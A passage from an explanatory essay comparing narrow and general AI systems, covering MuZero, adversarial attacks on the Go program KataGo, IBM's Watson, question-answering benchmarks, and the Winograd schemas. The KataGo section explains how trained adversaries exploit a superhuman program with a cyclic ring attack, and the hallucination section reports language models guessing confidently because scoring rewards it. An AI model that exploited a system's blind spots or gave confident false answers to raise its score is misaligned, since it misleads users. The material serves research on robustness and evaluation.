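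AlphaZero still needed the rules during its search, to work out what each move would lead to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removed this requirement. One part of MuZero's network turns the board or screen into a set of numbers. A second part takes those numbers and a possible move, and predicts the numbers for the situation after the move, along with any points scored. A third turns the numbers into move probabilities and a value. The search can then look many moves ahead without consulting the rules. The numbers don't have to describe the board in any recognisable way, because the network is trained only to make accurate predictions.

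MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a new record for average score across 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best system in 42 of them. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it as having no knowledge of the rules, which is a little too strong, because it still received a list of the legal moves in the current position and relied on game software to enforce the rules and keep score while it trained. The method had become much more general, but the systems it produced were still specialists.

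### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a free Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, and with enough search it is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network in its search to predict KataGo's replies.

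The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, when it played without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple restriction on passing stopped this completely. The researchers then attacked the restricted version and obtained a second adversary, which became known for its cyclic attack.

The cyclic adversary leads KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones around a smaller adversary group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. A human player would see the danger and either escape or capture something in time. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before, by which time it could no longer save the ring.

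This adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond the best humans. At ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, which means no single scale of strength can rank it, KataGo and human players.

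People can use the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs. Kasparov beat Deep Blue in a similar way in 1996, but the KataGo attack works on a program that no human could beat by ordinary play.

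### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 steps, still using rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo's extra training had more than doubled. A new cyclic adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 steps of search. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. That attack won 91% of games at 512 steps of search, but fewer against deeper search.

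A second defence trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, each against the latest version of the other. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games at 512 steps. It won only 4% at 4,096 steps, so the defence helped. But the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps.

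The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might use a local shortcut to judge whether a group is alive, one that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached top human level, but a cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games.

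### Is narrow training to blame?

With the convolutional network ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, though they leave open that the fault lies in deep learning more generally. Self-play is a plausible cause because a program that misjudges rings trains against an opponent that misjudges them too, so neither side learns to attack them or gets punished for building them. Idealised self-play ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit, but real training evidently stops well short of that.

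But missing experience can't fully explain these failures. The repaired versions of KataGo had practised on many ring positions, and the nine-round defender had lost to one kind of ring after another. Both still failed against rings that looked only slightly different to a human. They seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning that any ring can be captured like any other group.

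Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and large language models also fail badly on inputs designed to make them fail. Neither kind of system learns mainly through self-play, and language models are far from narrow, so these weaknesses don't require narrow training, although it might make them worse. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been one of the easier places to remove such weaknesses, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the programs are far above human level, but Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

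KataGo's narrowness makes its vulnerability to the cyclic attack harder to fix in one respect. People can explain the defense to a novice, but KataGo can't use an explanation, so its developers have to generate more games and hope it learns the defense from them. A general model could process the explanation, though it might still fail to apply it during play.

A fairer test of self-play would keep the program narrow and change how it learns. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods such as DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego by approximating a strategy that no opponent can exploit. If a Go program trained that way withstood new attackers, self-play would be to blame for KataGo's weakness, since both programs would be equally narrow.

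## Question answering: from Watson on Jeopardy! to general language models

Contestants on Jeopardy!, an American television quiz, have to interpret clues written in ordinary language about any subject, whereas chess and Go programs never have to interpret a sentence. In February 2011 Watson, a computer system IBM had built to play the quiz, beat the show's two most successful champions. A narrow system had apparently done a language task of the kind people called AI-complete. But the quiz covers only a small part of question answering, and general language models later did much of the rest.

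### What the quiz demands

On Jeopardy!, three contestants face a board of 30 clues in six categories. The host reads a clue, and the first player to press a buzzer may answer it. A correct answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, and a wrong answer subtracts it. Players therefore have to judge how likely they are to be right before they buzz.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) analysed nearly 2,000 past *Jeopardy!* games. Winners typically got to answer 40 to 50% of the clues and were right on 85 to 95% of those. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% of the clues and was right on 92% of those.

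Jeopardy! clues cover too many subjects for anyone to write rules for each one. In a sample of 20,000 clues, IBM's researchers found 2,500 words for the kind of thing the clue asked for, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver". The 200 most common covered less than half the clues. Looking up the answer in a database worked for fewer than 2%. Four people at IBM had already spent six years on a question-answering system that ranked among the best of its day, and it got 13% of Jeopardy! clues right. Ferrucci (2013), who led the Watson project, recalled that executives had proposed the idea around the company for several years and that most people thought it was impossible.

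IBM and the Jeopardy! producers agreed that Watson would face no clues with pictures or recordings, and no categories that the host has to explain aloud.

### One clue, step by step

IBM called Watson's design DeepQA. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate part of it with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Richard Nixon, whom Gerald Ford pardoned.

DeepQA first analyses the clue. It looks for the word or phrase that the answer would replace, here "He", so the answer should be a man. It also looks for relations between the things mentioned, here that somebody pardoned this man on a particular date. If a clue has several possible readings, DeepQA pursues them in parallel instead of choosing one at the start.

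Watson then searches its stored texts for possible answers and pulls out several hundred candidates, including names, article titles and other short snippets. Most of them are wrong. If the right answer isn't among them, Watson can't recover later, so IBM tuned the search to miss as little as possible. For 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. A quick filter then cuts the list to about 100.

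Next, DeepQA gathers evidence for each remaining candidate by searching again with the candidate's name added to the words of the clue. One passage it finds is "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 separate programs, called scorers, then rate how well the evidence supports each candidate. One counts the words that the clue and passage share, giving more weight to rare words. Another looks for similar sequences of words, such as the date. Ford and Nixon score about equally on both, since their names are in the same sentence. A third scorer compares the grammatical and logical structure of the clue and the passage. The answer to the clue is the person who received the pardon, and in the passage that is Nixon, so Ford gets a lower score.

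Other clues depended on other scorers. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. A scorer that compared dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

DeepQA then merges candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Nixon" and "Richard Nixon", and combines all their scores into a confidence. A simple way to do this is to take a weighted sum s of a candidate's scores and convert it into a number between 0 and 1:

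confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If s were 1.6 for Nixon and −1.6 for Ford, their confidences would be about 0.83 and 0.17. Watson's actual calculation had several layers and used different models for different types of clue. Watson learned the weights from old clues with known answers, so nobody had to decide by hand how much a matching date should count compared with a matching sentence structure.

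Finally, Watson decides whether to buzz. With confidence p on a $1,000 clue, the expected gain from answering is

1,000 × p − 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000 × (2p − 1)

For a $1,000 clue, the expected gain from answering is $660 at a confidence of 0.83, and it is negative when confidence is below one half. Watson also considered the state of the game, since a player far behind near the end may need to take a bet with a negative expected gain.

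### The match

On a single processor core, Watson could take nearly two hours to answer one clue. IBM spread the work across 90 servers with 2,880 cores and 16 terabytes of memory, which cut the time to between one and six seconds, according to IBM's *Watson* (2011). The system stored about 200 million pages of text and had no internet connection during play.

Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter in two games, broadcast over three nights from 14 February 2011. According to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, it finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Its most famous mistake came at the end of the first game, when it answered "Toronto" in the category US Cities. It added five question marks to show low confidence, but every player has to answer the final clue.

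Two games are a small sample, and buzzer speed affects who wins, so larger tests give a better idea of what Watson could do. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that Watson got 71.1% of 3,508 unseen clues right when it had to answer them all. It did better when it could skip clues; a version from about a year before the match was right about 85% of the time on the 70% of clues where its confidence was highest.

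Jeopardy! was easier than many language tasks because contestants can decline to answer. They can skip a clue that depends on an obscure pun, while a translator has to translate every sentence.

### How narrow was Watson?

Watson combined more than 130 component projects, totaling over 500,000 lines of code, rather than relying on a single model of language. No component contributed very much alone. When Brown and colleagues removed all 50 evidence scorers, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 50.0%, but removing any single scorer lowered it by less than one percentage point. The scorers were crude checks, and none represented what a sentence means, but combining them using learned weights improved accuracy substantially.

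Some of this work was useful only for the quiz. Watson had special methods for puzzle categories, such as those with rhyming answers, and a betting strategy. But Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that DeepQA was "not specific to the Jeopardy Challenge", and they had some evidence for this. In 2008 they tried it on questions from TREC, an evaluation for researchers in text search, and it got about 35% right. They then spent a few weeks adding components from two older systems designed for TREC, and retrained the weights on TREC questions. Accuracy rose above 60%, while neither older system had reached 50%.

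By 2010 DeepQA scored 51% on TREC questions before any adaptation, up from 35% two years earlier, and 67% after adaptation. The team had spent those two years preparing for Jeopardy!, so some of what they built for the quiz evidently helped with other questions too.

Deep Blue's chess knowledge could not be reused in this way. Still, TREC and Jeopardy! questions both call for short facts that someone has written down. The experiment showed that engineers could adapt DeepQA from one factual quiz to another with a few weeks' work, but IBM went on to promise much more than that.

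### Watson in medicine

The day after the victory, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia, as Lohr reported in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021). Medicine came first, and according to slides hosted by NIST, the American standards institute, it required medical texts, sample medical questions with answers for relearning the weights, and new specialised components. Ferrucci hoped for a system that would discuss a case with doctors and show them the evidence behind each possible diagnosis.

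The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM in 2012, according to Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. They planned a program that would interpret patient records and medical literature to help doctors choose treatments (The Texas Tribune, 2013). The project cost about $62 million, including $39 million paid to IBM. A university audit found that, as of September 2016, the system was not in clinical use and nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson, according to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*.

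Bad management may explain part of this. CIO reported that the audit concerned procurement, and that almost all of the spending had gone ahead without the board's approval. But the project's leader, Lynda Chin, also described technical obstacles in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that appeared in Scientific American. Medical records are full of abbreviations, errors and personal shorthand, and getting Watson to extract information from them proved much harder than expected. There were also too few patients to learn from. Chin said that even 10,000 people with lung cancer were not many for finding which groups respond to which treatment.

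IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. It searched the medical literature for relevant studies, but its recommendations came entirely from what those doctors had taught it. After nearly six years, they had trained it on seven types of cancer. At a training session that reporters attended, the specialists were unsure what to recommend for some bladder cancer patients because there was little evidence, but they had to enter an answer.

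Most studies of the product measured how often it agreed with local doctors. A Danish hospital found agreement of about 33% and decided not to buy the product. The review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* covers 26 studies, in which agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement doesn't show that the product improved anyone's care, and a low figure may only mean that doctors in Denmark and New York treat patients differently.

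In slides from June and July 2017, an IBM health executive cited "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from Watson, according to Healthcare Dive. STAT, which obtained the slides, reported that no patients had died as a result. MM+M reported that by 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson.

This record counts against IBM's claims about reuse, but it is weaker evidence against narrow systems in medicine. Watson for Oncology barely tested whether DeepQA could learn to choose treatments, because doctors supplied the choices. Oncology also lacked the accepted answers that came with the more than 14,000 old Jeopardy! clues Watson could learn from. Cancer specialists often disagree and may not find out for years who was right.

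### From fifty scorers to one model

Meanwhile, other researchers were working on open-domain question answering, in which a system receives a factual question on any subject and must find the answer itself. In 2017 Danqi Chen and colleagues published DrQA, which became a standard example of the retrieve-and-read approach. Its search component picks five Wikipedia articles that share distinctive words with the question, and a neural network called the reader marks the stretch of text most likely to be the answer. Given the sentence about the pardon, the reader would have to mark "Nixon" and not "Ford". DrQA's reader learned to make such distinctions from example questions and passages, whereas IBM had needed separate, partly handwritten scorers.

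Two collections of questions became common tests. TriviaQA, from 2017, is closer to Jeopardy! and contains about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts. Natural Questions, from 2019, uses queries that people typed into Google.

In 2020 Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer dropped the search step. They fine-tuned T5, a language model pretrained on web text, to answer questions without looking anything up, so any facts it used had to be in its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, published a few months later, needed neither search nor fine-tuning. Its developers put 64 example questions and answers in the prompt, followed by the new question. RAG, a retrieve-and-read system from the same year, joined a pretrained language model to a search component and trained the two together. The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

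| System | Source of the facts | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | its weights | 60.5 | 36.6 |
| RAG, fine-tuned | Wikipedia search and its weights | 68.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-3, examples in the prompt | its weights | 71.2 | 29.9 |

GPT-3 beat a system built for question answering on the trivia questions, using the same weights it used to translate sentences and do arithmetic. It did much worse on Natural Questions, and its developers suggested that these questions depend more on fine details from Wikipedia. Such details are easier to get right with the text at hand.

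A specialist system won the quiz in 2011, and general models began to take over open-ended question answering about a decade later. In 2020, though, specialist systems were still competitive and led on one of the two tests. Like GPT-3, they had broad pretraining, so the results are better evidence that open-ended questions need broad pretraining than that they need a single model for every task.

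General models gained a clearer advantage on questions without a short answer. Watson could name the man Ford pardoned, but it couldn't explain why Ford did it, because its candidate answers were snippets from its sources. Current assistants can explain the reasons, compare historians' views of them and answer a follow-up question. Many also use retrieval, as RAG did, by searching the web, and a general model chooses the searches and writes the answer.

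### Expert questions and invented answers

General models now also answer questions that few people can. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% on a 198-question subset in November 2025. Humanity's Last Exam excluded any question that the leading models of the day could answer. The best score on it without search or other tools rose from under 10% in January 2025 to 37.5% that November.

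The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also lists answering expert-level questions in mathematics and science among the things general models do well. It describes the models' abilities as "jagged" because leading systems still struggled with some apparently simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in an image.

General models have answered questions they should have declined more often than Watson's designers would have accepted. When they lack a fact, they often produce a plausible false one, called a hallucination. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models, without web access, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined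 52%.

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher. Under Jeopardy! rules, with every question worth one point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in the accompanying paper that such leaderboards are one reason hallucinations persist. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than "I don't know", guessing never lowers a model's expected score, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

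Large models had the same problem. On AA-Omniscience, a test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 53%. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 88% and declined to answer the rest.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t and subtract t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model then gains from answering only if its chance of being right is above t. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, as on Jeopardy!. For medical questions, a tester might set t at 0.9, so that one wrong answer would cancel nine right ones.

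## Commonsense: the Winograd schemas and fine-tuned language models

Unlike the facts tested in quizzes, commonsense is mostly knowledge that nobody bothers to write down, such as that a large object won't fit in a small container. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test of commonsense called the Winograd Schema Challenge, and within a decade language models scored almost as well as humans. The first models to reach 90% combined broad pretraining with fine-tuning on pronoun puzzles, so it isn't obvious whether they count as narrow or general.

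### One word that changes the answer

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two. Each contains a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and the different word changes which one it refers to. This is the standard example:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

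"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Most people see this without noticing any ambiguity. Grammar doesn't help, because the two sentences have the same structure. A rule such as "choose whatever comes first" gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The reader has to know that when one thing won't fit inside another, either the first is too big or the second is too small.

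Winograd schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 example was about councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared (or advocated) violence. According to New York University's online collection of schemas, Winograd observed that anyone translating the sentence into French would have to work out who "they" were, because the French pronoun has a gender.

A program taking the test sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and picks one of two answers. Guessing scores 50% on average, and people scored between 92% and 97% in most studies.

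Levesque wanted a replacement for the Turing Test. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, he, Davis and Morgenstern objected that the test rewards deception, since a machine has to pretend to be a person and can evade questions with jokes and changes of subject. A Winograd schema has one right answer and needs no expert judge. They also wanted the schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that simple statistics from a large body of text would not give the answer. They ruled out a pair of sentences about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant (or carcinogenic), since a program could solve it just by learning that pills don't get pregnant.

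They wrote that anything that passed the test would, with very high probability, be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. They expected a small language task to stand in for much of intelligence, though they did not use the term "AI-complete".

### Why writing the knowledge down stalled

Levesque and colleagues thought the knowledge-based approach was the most likely to succeed. In this approach, researchers write commonsense facts in a formal language and a program reasons with them. The program would translate the trophy sentence into a formula stating that the trophy does not fit in the suitcase and that some unknown x is too big. It would then find a rule about containers and deduce that x is the trophy. Levesque and colleagues were willing to accept statistical methods if those worked better, but doubted that such methods would extend to this kind of reasoning.

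The deduction was easier than preparing the input and background knowledge for it. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a reasoning program that solved 84.2% of 285 schema sentences when a person provided both. It solved fewer than half when an automatic parser prepared the input. A small mistake in the formula could make a sentence unsolvable, and each new sentence might need a rule that nobody had written.

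Hand-built programs also tended to work only on the examples their builders had in mind. One solved 69% of a selected group of schemas but did no better than chance on another group. The first program to beat chance on the standard set of 273 sentences appeared in 2018 and scored 57.1%. It relied mainly on evidence from web searches and did little reasoning.

By then the challenge had run once as a competition, at a 2016 AI conference. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) reports that four teams entered six systems. The first round had 60 pronoun problems, most taken from published books and articles because true Winograd schemas are hard to write. To win the $25,000 prize, a system had to score at least 90% in both rounds and come within five points of human performance.

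The best score on the day was 48.3%. Some of the input files contained unexpected punctuation, and on corrected files two systems by Quan Liu reached 58.3%. People scored above 90% on the same problems. No system qualified for the second round, so the organisers never gave anyone the real schemas. According to Kocijan and colleagues, most other entrants had supplied their programs only with the knowledge needed for the published examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new ones.

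### How the test fell

In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google tried something much simpler. A language model assigns a probability to any sequence of words by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it:

P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate noun and chose the more probable sentence. Suppose a model gives "is too big" a probability of 0.004 after "because the trophy" and 0.001 after "because the suitcase". If the two nouns are equally likely at that point, the model picks the trophy. Their models scored 63.7% with no training on pronoun problems. In early 2019 OpenAI's larger GPT-2 scored 70.7%, also without such training.

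The next step was to fine-tune BERT, a Google model pretrained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and others fine-tuned it on pronoun problems they had generated from Wikipedia, plus a set of problems written by students, and reached 72.5% on the Winograd schemas.

The big jump required far more examples. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write 77,000 questions modelled on the schemas. Other workers checked each one, and about 53,000 passed. The researchers then filtered out questions that a program might solve by using accidental patterns, such as a positive word in the sentence usually going with the more positive option.

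To filter the questions, the researchers first fine-tuned RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of them and set those aside. They used it to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers, and trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. Among the questions that the classifiers guessed right more than about three quarters of the time, they removed the 500 with the highest scores. They repeated the process until few such questions remained. This left 12,282 questions, on which people scored 94%. The researchers used some of these for testing and combined the rest with the rejected questions to make a training set of 40,938.

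For each question, RoBERTa scored the sentence twice, once with each option filled in. Fine-tuning adjusted the weights so that the right option scored higher. The resulting model got 79.1% on WinoGrande's test questions and 90.1% on the original schemas, which were not part of its fine-tuning.

| System | Training on pronoun problems | Original schemas (%) | WinoGrande (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's language models, 2018 | none | 63.7 | 50.9 |
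| GPT-2, 2019 | none | 70.7 | – |
| BERT, May 2019 | Wikipedia sentences and 1,322 student problems | 72.5 | – |
| RoBERTa, 2019 | 1,886 student problems | 83.1 | 58.9 |
| RoBERTa, 2019 | about 41,000 WinoGrande questions | 90.1 | 79.1 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | none, or examples in the prompt | 88.3 | 77.7 |
| T5, 2021 | WinoGrande and other commonsense questions | – | 91.3 |

GPT-3 nearly matched the fine-tuned RoBERTa on the original schemas without any fine-tuning. Its developers found that 132 of the schemas had appeared in its training text in some form, but its score fell by less than three points when they removed suspect questions from the test. So memorised answers probably explain little of the result.

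On WinoGrande, fine-tuned models kept their lead for longer. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) found that a model with 280 billion parameters, larger than GPT-3, trailed the fine-tuned T5 by more than ten points when tested without fine-tuning. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023 with a few examples in the prompt. That was still below what T5 had scored two years earlier with only 11 billion parameters. A general model could do the task reasonably well, but specialised training on top of broad pretraining achieved the highest score with fewer resources.

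### Did the winners use shortcuts?

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that much of this progress did not reflect better commonsense reasoning. They counted a pair of sentences as correct only when a model got both right, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande, got 89.7% of the original sentences right but only 79.4% of the pairs.

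Those two numbers match exactly if the model never missed both sentences of the same pair. In about a fifth of the pairs, then, it gave the same answer to both sentences. In the other four fifths, the changed word switched its answer, so a habit such as always choosing the first noun can't account for most of its score.

Another kind of shortcut does use the changed word. In one schema, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the reader must decide what has to be "repaired" or "removed". People often talk about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees, so the word alone suggests the answer. To measure this effect, Elazar and colleagues cut each sentence down to the part containing the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", and still offered the two options. These fragments don't contain enough information for a sensible answer, but RoBERTa got 64.9% right. When they dropped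 the schemas that people had already identified as easy in this way, it scored 59.9% on the fragments and 89.5% on the full sentences. These shortcuts therefore helped, but they leave most of the gap between guessing and 90% unexplained.

Sakaguchi and colleagues found that RoBERTa stayed at chance when they trained it only on the 9,248 training questions that had passed their filter, but reached 74.7% when they trained it on a set of 10,234 that included rejected questions. It may have learned accidental patterns from the rejected questions, or it may just have needed some easier ones to get started.

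Fine-tuned models were worse at judging explanations than at answering schema questions. *WinoWhy* (2020) tested whether models could tell good reasons for an answer from bad ones, and found that fine-tuning on WinoGrande helped RoBERTa only slightly. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to answer the questions better without learning the knowledge behind them.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's designers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, judged that it failed as a test of commonsense. People found the schemas easy and anyone could score the answers, as intended, but a system could solve them without being able to reason reliably about everyday situations. The group concluded that they had assumed a machine must do a task the way people do, a mistake also made about chess.

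In February 2011, Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for one narrow type of sentence and no progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was right, but that seems too generous, because the most important technique was pretraining on ordinary text, which also improved translation, summarising and question answering. GPT-3 came close to the record on the original schemas without any engineering aimed at them. Kocijan and colleagues also note that the criticisms from 2021 concern fine-tuned systems, not models that learned only from text.

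### Commonsense tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use WinoGrande, but a high score on it predicts other abilities inconsistently. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 openly available models on four popular commonsense tests, including WinoGrande, and on eight other tasks that require unstated knowledge. They examined whether scores on the popular tests help predict results on the other tasks after controlling for a model's size and its scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science.

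The popular tests consistently helped predict how well a model does on two of the eight tasks, working out what a person wrongly believes and telling whether a story is physically possible. They were little use for predicting how well a model recognises sarcasm. These details may not hold for current systems, because some of the task sets were very small, the smallest having 31 questions, and the models were older and smaller than the leading ones.

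A more vivid failure spread on social media in February 2026. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. A follow-up on 53 models found that only five answered correctly every time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, pointed out that a right answer to this question is also weak evidence, since a model that always recommends driving would get it right. They went back to Levesque's idea of using pairs. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, walking is the better answer. They started with 141 pairs of everyday choices and kept the 100 on which human raters largely agreed. The two versions in a pair typically differ by only a word or two. For each model they calculated

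S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often the model takes the more demanding option when the hidden requirement applies, and p_R is how often it takes that option when the requirement has gone. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always says "drive" scores 0.

| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
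| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The human score is slightly inflated, because the raters' agreement also determined which pairs stayed in the test. Even so, one of the ten models matched the raters and several came fairly close. The models' usual mistake was to apply a requirement that wasn't there. The exception was questions like the car wash, where something has to be physically present at the destination, and models still often got those wrong.

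These results make it hard to argue that general models have no commonsense, and developers have released stronger models since. But the same models can fail questions that any adult would find easy. Kocijan and colleagues expected roughly this kind of weakness in models that score well on short multiple-choice questions.

### Is a fine-tuned model narrow or general?

Whether the RoBERTa model that reached 90.1% counts as narrow or general depends on which of three tests one applies.

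One test is where the competence came from, which could be checked by removing the pretraining and seeing what is left. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) did something close to this in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* They took versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words, plus versions with random weights and no pretraining. They froze the weights and trained a small classifier on top for various language tasks.

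For most tasks, including grammatical ones, the models had nearly stopped improving by 100 million words of training text. Scores on Winograd-style pronoun problems rose substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. This evidence is indirect, because the models were frozen rather than fine-tuned, and the results on this task were noisy. But it suggests that the relevant knowledge came from a very large amount of general text and that the classifier could not supply it.

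Elazar and colleagues drew a nearly opposite conclusion, that much of the skill came from fine-tuning. They tested models of RoBERTa's generation without fine-tuning and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right. The models did no better than chance. The two findings are compatible if pretraining supplied knowledge that a model of that size could not use on these questions until it was fine-tuned. GPT-3's score supports this reading, since GPT-3 was larger, had more pretraining, and needed no fine-tuning. A great deal of the 2019 winner's ability therefore came from general training.

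Judged by what it could do after fine-tuning, RoBERTa looks narrow. Its builders had replaced the part that predicts missing words with one that scores each option, so it could no longer fill a gap in a text. It could do only a small family of tasks, all of them choices between short options. Besides resolving pronouns, it could answer questions from COPA, a test that asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event. For example, if I knock on my neighbour's door, is the neighbour more likely to invite me in or to leave the house? Sakaguchi and colleagues found that the model got 84.4% of the questions right without any training on COPA, compared with 99% for people.

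The remaining test is how much work it takes to adapt the model to a new task, which depends heavily on the task. With about 500 COPA examples, ordinary RoBERTa reached 86.4%, and the version already trained on WinoGrande reached 90.6%. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa reached only 58.6% with 640 examples and needed all 40,938 to reach 79.1%. In both cases engineers could reuse the expensive pretraining, so RoBERTa takes much less work to adapt than a Go network. But each new task required labelled examples and produced a different set of weights, whereas a user of GPT-3 only had to write a new prompt.

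| | Source of the skill | What the finished model does | Cost of a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's Go network | practice at Go | plays Go | training from scratch |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | mostly general text, plus about 41,000 examples | chooses between two options | hundreds to tens of thousands of examples |
| GPT-3 | general text | many unrelated language tasks | a new prompt |

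The Go network is narrow and GPT-3 is general on all three tests, but RoBERTa's classification depends on the test. It is general in its origin, narrow in what it can do, and in between in how much work it takes to adapt it to another task.

Whether to classify the fine-tuned RoBERTa as a narrow system depends on the purpose. It makes sense to do so when the worry is what a deployed system might do. But where its skill came from matters more for judging whether researchers could have solved the schemas by working only on pronouns. The record of the hand-built programs suggests that those researchers would have struggled.

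Safety arguments shouldn't rely too much on RoBERTa, though. It lost its other abilities partly because its builders changed its output to a score. Developers who fine-tune a current language model usually leave its output as text, so a model sold for one job may keep many of its earlier abilities, as some specialised translation models do.

### How official and scholarly definitions draw the line

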